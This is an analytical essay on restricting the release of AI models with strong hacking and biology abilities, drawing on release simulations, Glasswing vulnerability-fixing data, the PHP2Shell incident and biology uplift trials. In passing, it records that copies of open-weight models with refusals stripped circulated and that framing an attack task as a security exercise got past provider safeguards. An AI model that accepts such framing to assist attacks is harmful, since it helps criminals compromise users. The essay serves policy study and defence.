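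Giving both sides a better model at the same time helps the defender very little in this game. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent, rising from 0.27 to 0.34 on Landolt and colleagues' scale, and the defender's losses barely change. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the frequency drops to 0.26 and the losses shrink by more than a quarter. A better model speeds up both sides' work, but users install fixes no faster than before, so the attacker is ready earlier and has longer to do damage. Withholding the model from both sides also gives the defender no lead, which counts against delayed release and in favour of vetted access.

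For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate a best window of 24 weeks. The direction of this result is more convincing than its length, which halves if the game includes one flaw instead of two. The success rates come from five invented experts, all played by the language model GPT-5.1, and Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of delay themselves. Most importantly, their attacker can't find a substitute and waits until the laboratory releases the model. If an open-weight equivalent appeared after four months, the last six or seven weeks of the window would protect almost nobody. Saxe could also object that the game has one defender and one attacker, because he thinks the defenders' greatest strength is their number.

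### What Commey's simulation found

Commey's simulation returns to the curved damage function and gives every quantity a value. The function is

$$h(\Delta)=\frac{\kappa_h}{\gamma}\log\left(1+e^{\gamma\Delta}\right),$$

which is close to zero while defenders are far ahead and rises almost in a straight line once attackers are. At the baseline values, the defender-first window scores best with −1.067, followed by open weights with safeguards (−1.112), controlled access (−1.459) and open weights with minimal restrictions (−1.955). The best window lasts 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it lies so close to the two-year maximum that the simulation allows.

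Commey then varied thirteen of the inputs together and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. Every policy came first somewhere.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The 44% in the top line is the share of points, within ranges Commey picked, where publishing the weights comes out best. It isn't the probability that companies should publish their weights. The shares change considerably with the ranges. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it is almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Many of the wins are also tiny. In 118 of the 642 cases where the defender-first window is best, it beats the runner-up by less than 0.01.

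In this model, the harm done by unskilled attackers affects whether controlled access is the best option more than the speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, although debates about restrictions focus mostly on that speed. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse by unskilled attackers is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. The share falls from 25.3% when sophisticated attackers' substitution speed is in the slowest quarter to 12.9% when it is in the fastest.

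Some of the assumptions favour open weights. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights bring more than four times the ordinary benefit of controlled access. Commey varied the size of this advantage but kept the order of the policies. As the advantage grew, the share of cases in which controlled access came out best fell from 31.5% to 6.5%. Commey also assumes that controlled access leaves only 4% of the opportunistic misuse that unrestricted weights would allow, which favours control. The hacker in Addis Ababa used ordinary closed models, which suggests that 4% is optimistic for a service open to the public.

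That case also shows how broad Commey's "controlled access" is. It includes both a public service with filters and a model reserved for a few approved firms, and Saxe and Anthropic disagree about which of these to choose. The defender-first window doesn't quite describe Anthropic's policy either, because the window ends with published weights. In June, Anthropic replaced its restriction on Mythos-level abilities with a filtered public model whose weights remain closed.

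Safeguards on open weights do well in the simulation even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. If they deter a share $\delta$ of opportunistic misuse and waste a share $f$ of defenders' effort, they are worth having when

$$\delta m_O+\rho\,(I_O-I_G)>\beta f d_O+(b_O-b_G),$$

where $m_O$ is opportunistic misuse without safeguards and $\beta f d_O$ is the protection lost to them. The other terms are the differences in ordinary benefits and in one-time losses between weights with safeguards (G) and without (O). The baseline assumes $\delta=0.62$. For a model like GLM-5.3, whose safeguards gave way to simple tricks in most of Anthropic's tests, 0.62 looks high, unless most opportunistic attackers never try the tricks.

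None of the baseline numbers was measured, and some fit the evidence poorly. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers wait over a year on average, about twice the lag AISI measured in July. In the main ranges, defenders take three months to a year on average to deploy a protection, which excludes both a one-month software repair and a five-year programme. The simulation therefore can't show which policy is best in those two cases, where the deployment formula gives the clearest answers.

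Commey's model also treats attackers' and defenders' waits as independent, although the publication of one strong open-weight model can end both at once. An attacker either has the ability or doesn't, so there is no room for a substitute that is half as good. The model assumes that approved defenders never leak the AI model and that their fixes always work. Using it for a real decision would require six quantities that Commey says nobody has measured: how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take, how quickly access becomes working protection, how much harm comes from people who could act only after an easy public release, how much wider participation adds to defence, and how often a provider's filters block legitimate defensive work.

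### When knowledge helps defenders

Commey's two most important rates draw on an older analysis of scientific publishing, Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They wrote it after the argument over GPT-2's release, in which both sides had made comparisons with computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". One of the Brown University students who replicated the model replied that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, so a delay of several months was excessive. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison held.

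Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, or can't understand and apply it. It helps defenders more if many people will work on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution is easy to spread. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what a developer publishes. A scientific idea mostly helps strong research groups, while finished model weights help people who could never have paid for the training.

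Shevlane and Dafoe also answer the claim that restrictions are pointless because spies can get around them. They want researchers to consider the whole population of wrongdoers, not just the most capable ones. Commey's results for opportunistic attackers support this view.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that even a researcher who expects somebody else to publish the same work soon should ignore that and ask which decision he or she would want the whole field to make. Commey instead counts competitors' releases as one of the routes in $\lambda_S$. Commey's approach is better for estimating what one company's restriction will achieve, because Z.ai's decision to publish doesn't depend on what Anthropic would want the whole field to do. Shevlane and Dafoe's question suits somebody writing a rule for all developers, for the same reason that a government needs a fixed baseline.

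In their comparison, openness helps defenders most in software. A maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. By contrast, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. Some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine. Instructions for enriching uranium help a country build a bomb but don't help it build a shelter. In Commey's terms, $\mu$ is high for a browser and low for a building's locks, and there may be no defense to deploy against a nuclear weapon.

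Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking mainly of faked voices and false news, which exploit habits of trust that nobody can patch. In 2026 the most disputed AI ability is finding and exploiting software flaws, and they considered software the easiest field to defend. But their optimism about software depended on defenders writing fixes and getting them installed within weeks, and they wrote before a model could find thousands of flaws.

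## Software vulnerabilities: what defenders did with the head start in 2026

Between April and August 2026, about 50 organisations, and later about 200, had a model that could find thousands of software flaws and build attacks from them, while no equally capable model was available to download. This period is the closest thing so far to a test of the two views. Toner would expect defenders to use the time to get ahead, while Saxe would expect a few vetted firms to get through only a small part of the work.

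Press reports often conflate four numbers: how many organisations had the model, how many flaws they found, how many of those flaws were fixed, and how many fixes reached people's machines. Only the last measures protection, and the published tallies don't include it.

### What Project Glasswing produced

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with about 50 partners. It committed $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in cash donations, according to *Claude Mythos #2* in the newsletter thezvi. The split between model use and cash looks wrong in hindsight, because finding flaws soon became the easy part.

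*Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. The report gives no total for the partners' fixes, though it mentions that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

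In June, about 150 more organisations joined, many of them from industries that the first group had mostly missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, so a water company that got the model in June had less than three months before anyone could download something similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools, far more than the project's 200 partners.

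The public record is better for open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. After the model flags a possible flaw, a person reproduces it, checks that no fix exists, and reports it to the maintainers, who have to write the fix. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the counts for 2 November.

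| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Fix installed by users | no count |

VulnCheck, a security company that tracks the flaws attackers exploit, calls 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It points out that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the two months to November.

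Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is unfair, because no outside reviewer had looked at most of the findings, and maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them. Against the 5,087 reported flaws, 217 fixes is about 4%. The ledger is also out of date. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later Anthropic tally of 629 confirmed fixes among the 5,087 flaws, or 12%. Many of the reports had only just gone out, but nearly eight months after the launch, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no confirmed fix.

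Defenders had too few people to check and fix the flaws. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings straight to maintainers who sign up for it, without a human check. This clears Anthropic's backlog by moving the checking to maintainers, who have even less time. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

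The fix counts also leave out the risk that someone else will find a flaw while its report waits in the queue. VulnCheck found two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and takes this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws during the wait. If other researchers can do that, so can criminals. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives software makers 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in another's results. A flaw that Mythos Preview found in April may therefore have become known to others before August, even though no open-weight model matched Mythos Preview until then. The duplicates also mean that defenders would have found some of these flaws without Glasswing, so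 not all of its fixes count as extra preparation.

One figure in the May update supports Saxe fairly well. Anthropic had just released Claude Security, a tool that lets business customers scan their own code with its public models. In three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the 629 confirmed fixes from the open-source programme. Anthropic says this is because companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The comparison is rough, since the update doesn't include the severity of the 2,100 flaws, and the 629 excludes any flaws the Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. But it suggests that giving a weaker model to people who can change the code may do more good than giving a stronger one to people who can only report flaws.

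OpenAI ran a similar programme, though less has been published about its results. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned for defensive work, as OpenAI's response to Mythos in April. Daybreak followed. By November, OpenAI had demonstrated an automated process that found and patched hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) lists Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the vetted defenders using GPT-6 Cyber. Having the model write fixes as well as find flaws is the right idea, given where Glasswing got stuck. But someone still has to review each fix, and a repaired kernel protects a router only after the manufacturer passes it on.

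### Firefox, the best case

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, got more out of early access than anyone else with published figures. It fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mythos Preview helped find 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. One of the disclosed flaws had survived 20 years of expert review and automated testing.

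The model itself made much of the difference. Anthropic says that Mozilla found less than a tenth as many flaws in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, which anyone could use. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, because it is a good reason to let Mozilla have the restricted model before criminals do and also shows how much a defender without access was missing.

But Mozilla's engineers also built a system around the model to direct it to particular parts of the code, reproduce the flaws it found and filter out noise, and over 100 people contributed code to the fixes. A library with two volunteer maintainers could have received the same model on the same day and fixed only a dozen flaws.

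The 180 high-severity flaws also did not each give an attacker a way into a computer. Mozilla gives that rating to flaws with dangerous symptoms, generally without checking whether an attack would work. An attacker usually needs several flaws, because Firefox runs a website's code in a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine. Some of the model's attempts to break out of that process failed because Mozilla had already made a change that blocked a whole class of attacks.

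Mozilla's figures end with fixes shipped and don't cover how many were installed. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users probably had the April fixes within days or weeks. For Firefox, at least, the number of fixes shipped is a decent guide to the number installed.

### The patch gap

Firefox is also the best evidence that a fix can create a new danger. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so an attacker can read a security fix as soon as it appears in the code, work out what flaw it repairs, and attack users who haven't received the fix yet. The time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines is called the patch gap. This gap has always existed, but exploiting it took expertise and a lot of time, so few attackers bothered.

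In October, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could compromise new versions of Firefox. They tried to act as an unskilled hacker would, and gave the model only what was public on the day of each release. It compromised all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and was allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. No provider's safeguards stopped the model. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could just as easily describe it that way.

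The $1,000 figure excludes start-up costs. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, mostly on preparation and early tests, or about $17,000 for each version it broke. A teenager with a grudge doesn't have that much money, but a ransomware gang does, and it can spread the expense over many more victims and releases. Anyone who buys or steals a finished set-up can also run further attacks at the low price.

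Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about the same but failed. Epoch doesn't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attempts with better instructions or a newer open-weight model might succeed.

Five months after Mozilla's record April, all six attacks on Firefox, the best-prepared project in Glasswing's published results, succeeded. Mozilla's April work was still useful, because every flaw it removed was one fewer for GLM-5.3 to find. In the attacks on the most recent versions, the recently fixed flaw was not enough to get past Firefox's other protections, and the model also needed a flaw that nobody had published. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release.

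Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates. If developers publish fixes evenly through the week and each goes out in the next release, an attacker who needs two days to build an attack from a published fix would be ready before the release for about 70% of fixes. One who needs 12 hours would be ready for 93%. In practice a fix may spend longer in test versions, so Epoch recommends moving fixes to users faster and keeping them private until they are ready. Secrecy helps less for programs whose code isn't published, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can also work out fixes from finished Windows updates.

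Each fix that Mozilla published in April gave attackers a clue about the flaw it repaired, but few of them could exploit the flaw before users received the update. By October, anyone who could set up GLM-5.3 had a good chance of doing so. A large clean-up is therefore much safer before an open-weight equivalent appears than after, and delaying it doesn't reduce the work. This is one of the better arguments for a restriction, though neither side of the debate makes much of it.

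### After GLM-5.3's release

By one measure, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had kept back. The web host Donweb's blog post *GLM-5.3* reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-flash, runs on equipment that costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, according to an estimate on the programmer's blog jyn.dev. Other groups soon published copies with the refusals removed.

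The release also helped defenders. According to Axios, Z.ai said in August that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered free scans to open-source projects. This may have been the first good offer that year for maintainers whom Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't approved.

Little else seemed to happen for over a month. In its post, Donweb said it had found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October.

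The emergency known as PHP2Shell came two weeks later. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and the flaws let an attacker take over a server without logging in. The plan was a coordinated disclosure, in which the public learns the details only once a fix is ready. The case for a head start depends on defenders working this way.

At least one attacker was trying to use the PHP flaws four days before anyone could install a fix. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's security staff, who later identified an attack attempted on 17 October. According to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), a post about the flaws leaked onto a popular technology forum on 20 October, before the planned disclosure, and PHP's developers released the fixes on the afternoon of the 21st. Since the attempt came three days before the public leak, either the details had already leaked privately or somebody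 had found the flaws independently.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity by attackers shortly after the fix was released, and many servers running outdated versions of PHP. A researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server set up as a challenge with $2,000 in Bitcoin on it. Most of the attackers' activity seems to have been probing, since SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found real break-ins, but not on a mass scale, by late October. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another PHP flaw that reopened the same route of attack.

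### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

On 6 October, Nathan Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". By then, GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. Lambert expected such a leak to cause more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk".

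By 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it". The month had become known as "Black October" because of PHP2Shell and a serious flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store code, and the crypto exchange Binance had paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert conceded that "fine" undersold the expensive and turbulent change the software industry faced, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described it in measured terms.

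Some critics had told Lambert that nobody predicted a true disaster. He answered with quotations, including podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". This is a fair criticism of Wiblin, but it applies less to Fasano and colleagues, who wrote only that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. Lambert's site, Interconnects, had also been more cautious earlier. Its *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* called an open-weight Mythos a harder case than previous scares, because the weakness of digital infrastructure is real and visible.

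The larger problem is that Lambert uses what happened in August and September to judge what would have happened in April. If Mythos had leaked in April, Firefox would still have had hundreds of flaws, which Mozilla had fixed by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. We should expect a quiet September both if the danger was exaggerated and if it was real but the preparation worked, so the quiet doesn't favour either explanation.

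A third explanation is that the attacks were slow to start or hard to see. Criminals need time to adopt a tool, and spies try not to be noticed. A victim who notices a break-in can rarely tell which model wrote the code, and a model run on the attacker's own machine leaves no records with a provider. We would therefore expect to see no attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 after a month in almost any case.

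VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of Anthropic's 442 catalogued flaws. This finding has the same weakness, because the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or users may have installed the fixes in time.

The fix counts are somewhat more informative. Only 629 of the thousands of reported flaws had confirmed fixes, and most open-source software was about as vulnerable in September as in April, so preparation is a poor explanation for why it saw few break-ins. Preparation is a better explanation for Firefox and perhaps for the partners' own products, whose fix totals outsiders don't know. Separating the explanations properly would require comparing break-ins involving products that Glasswing covered with those involving similar products that it didn't, before and after August.

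Even if Lambert's assessment of "more or less fine" is right, the restriction may still have had value, because he accepts that a leak would have caused a clear increase in incidents. His assessment doesn't establish whether a few months without that increase justified the restriction's drawbacks.

### What six months buys

How much a defender gains from a delay depends mostly on how a fix gets from its author to the machine.

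| Software | What has to happen | Known times |
|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | The maker ships the next release | Weekly releases |
| Open-source component | Volunteers write a fix, then other products adopt it | Two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw |
| Website on a supported version of PHP | The operator installs the update | One operator updated over 300 sites in 24 hours |
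| Website on PHP 8.1 or older | The operator moves to a newer version | No regular fix exists |
| Industrial, medical or embedded system | Staff visit the machine, schedule a shutdown or replace it | Often longer than 30 to 45 days |

A browser gets about 26 releases in six months. That is enough time to find and remove many old flaws, as Mozilla did in one month, and to speed up releases before attackers can exploit the patch gap, though the gap remains.

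Maintainers' time limits how fast flaws in open-source components get fixed. A maintainer who fixed serious flaws one at a time, at two weeks each, would fix 13 in six months. Two weeks is the time until the fix appears, so a maintainer may well handle several at once. Another six months would allow 13 more fixes, but a second maintainer could add the same number without any restriction on AI.

The PHP emergency shows how much an operator's preparation matters. Deniz describes a team that updated more than 300 websites in a day because it already had a list of which server ran which version and could upgrade them automatically. Deniz is promoting the tool that did this, but the point is sound. Sites on PHP 8.1 or older had no supported update to install, only minimal source code fixes for a few versions. Six months is plenty of time to build a list of servers or move an old site to a newer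 version, but many operators started on the day of the emergency, when there was too little time to do either.

Old industrial, medical and embedded systems are harder to patch, and there is less evidence about them. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to agree a separate timetable with the maker when a flaw in critical infrastructure can't be fixed within 30 or 45 days. jyn.dev explains that critical systems often need a visit in person or a carefully staged update to avoid downtime, and that a patched Linux kernel doesn't help a power grid running Windows Server 2012. Neither source gives a typical time for updating these systems. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that some power-station software goes unpatched for years, very few of these machines will be updated within six months. By the deployment formula, a two-year job has about a 14% chance of finishing in that time.

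Systems that receive fixes late can even end up worse off. When a maker publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw, and a machine that won't receive the fix for two years is exposed until then. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a fix instead of 45, which suits browsers much better than hospital scanners. Models now rediscover flaws so often that the flaw might have come out anyway, but the scanner's owner gains nothing from the fix until the scanner receives it.

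A hospital or water company can make itself less dependent on patches in six months. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough records of network activity. jyn.dev also recommends dividing networks into separate parts, testing backups and practising a restart from nothing. Software makers can help by removing features that attackers could reach, which also protects against undiscovered flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for such opportunities in 25 open-source projects, and quotes security researcher Halvar Flake as calling this "the one thing that reliably works".

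Little of this work requires Mythos Preview. A water company that wasn't a partner could have started in April if it had the staff and somebody had told it what was coming. By October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into three levels of access. The experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered repair the bottleneck.

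## Biological weapons: defences that take years and attacks that are rare

A software maker can repair a flaw once and send the repair to every machine, but protecting people from a biological weapon means manufacturing vaccines and masks, getting a dose to each person and fitting a mask to each face. Six months is enough time for 26 browser releases, but not for much of this manufacturing and distribution.

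Biological attacks are also far rarer than break-ins. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent them. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, also tried biological agents but failed. But a single successful attack with a pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill millions.

Biological attacks are so rare that it is nearly impossible to judge a restriction by what happens while it lasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate, which includes laboratory accidents, was 0.3%. If that is about right, more than 99.8% of six-month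 periods will pass without such an outbreak, whether or not companies restrict their models. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments on how much the models would help an attacker.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the best models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse classifiers switched off. Both groups spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, working without guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from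 its genetic sequence. The virus they used doesn't cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

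This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in two months. But it doesn't show that they made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and it gave people about 156 hours, when a real attacker could take longer.

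Part of the trouble was bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chats and notebooks for one of the tasks. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who started it as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. At that rate, about 25 would have succeeded if all 60 had used a workable plan. That estimate is probably too high, because people who can tell good advice from bad may also be better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

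The trial would be slow to repeat. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. It ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Nobody has properly measured how far open-weight models lag behind in biology, but if the gap is four to eight months there too, the results of a trial like this come out at about the time that anyone can download a model that matches the ones tested. METR thinks future trials can be faster.

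Models help novices much more with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with AI beat novices with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate over eight sets of tasks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites another study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The difference in success rates is somewhat smaller than the difference in odds. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% of the AI group had.

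Neither of these figures measures the increase in the chance of an attack. A written protocol is one requirement among several, and the laboratory trial found a much smaller effect on the work itself. Specialists' intuition isn't a safe substitute for a trial. Before the results came out, the virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, while the superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate predictions, expected 16%. This is a reason for caution about *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users to a weapon.

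### What the developers found

Companies mostly test whether a model improves plans for an attack, because these tests are quick and don't need a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects earlier results. Anthropic found no significant uplift in a controlled trial with 30 experts in 2024. In 2025 it reported uplift of 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4, though a separate laboratory trial with eight people found none.

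By June 2026, Anthropic was testing Mythos 5 against two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. The higher one requires that it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold because it couldn't show otherwise. It concluded that the model hadn't crossed the higher one, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

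The most worrying result came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a separate trial, five teams planned a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic can't check whether the model's designs would work, because that would mean making them.

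The next round, in September, looked slightly less alarming. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. In a similar crop exercise, the specialist teams did marginally better. Anthropic again found that the model produced few new ideas, gave over-optimistic plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same two conclusions about the thresholds.

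Anthropic is evaluating its own products, with outside experts doing some of the grading, and the panels are very small. Still, these tests suggest that the models help trained people more than beginners, because trained people ask better questions and notice errors. The laboratory trial excluded trained people. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five worrying uses of Claude in biology, all by scientists, that Anthropic disclosed in September.

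That makes vetted access less effective, because a scientist with bad intentions may have a real university post, whereas a hacker in Addis Ababa can't easily prove that he works for a hospital. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a November release that puts biology safeguards on the public model and lets organisations doing biomedical research apply for the version without them. Vetting should stop most opportunists, but for an insider it mainly adds a record of their requests and the knowledge that someone may read it. Anthropic admits that a determined state would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

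All these figures compare a model with the internet or with no help, so they don't show how much it adds beyond the best model attackers can already download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rare attempt to measure this. Before releasing Beam, its developer gave novices five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous historical virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial had a small sample and one extreme result, so it can't support that conclusion. Still, the comparison was the right one, and a larger version would be more useful than another test against a search engine.

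### Which defences a few months can advance

Toner's list of preparations includes DNA screening, protective equipment and broad antiviral drugs, which take very different amounts of time to prepare. The times below are rough estimates.

| Defence | What six months can add | What takes longer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | More suppliers check customers and sequences; a government finishes a rule | Coverage of suppliers in every country: several years | The update to the US framework, due in August 2025, is unfinished |
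| Wastewater and sequencing surveillance | More sampling sites in an existing network | A network that reliably notices unknown pathogens: two to five years | Many countries have networks from the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly aimed at known pathogens |
| Broad vaccines and antivirals | Contracts, trial plans and reserved factory space | The products themselves: five to fifteen years | Decades of work on a universal influenza vaccine, with none in routine use |
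| Protective equipment | Orders from existing factories for hospitals and other essential workers | New factories and stocks for most of the population: one to three years | Stocks differ greatly between countries |
| Cleaner indoor air | Portable filters in hospitals and some schools | Refitting most buildings: ten years or more | Most buildings have no equipment meant to remove pathogens |

DNA screening is the best candidate for a defence to finish during a short delay. Suppliers make DNA to order, so checking customers and their orders can stop someone who has a good plan but no material. The technology exists, and the remaining work is mostly setting rules and getting suppliers to participate. Yet CSIS reports that the update to the American rules is more than a year late, which is longer than any recent estimate of the lag. By the deployment formula used earlier, a measure that takes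 six months on average has a 43% chance of being ready within a half-year window and before attackers find a substitute.

A broad vaccine has to be ready before anyone knows which virus to expect. The first COVID-19 vaccines, which may seem to contradict the table, targeted one known virus. Regulators authorised them in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and by then the pandemic had killed well over a million people.

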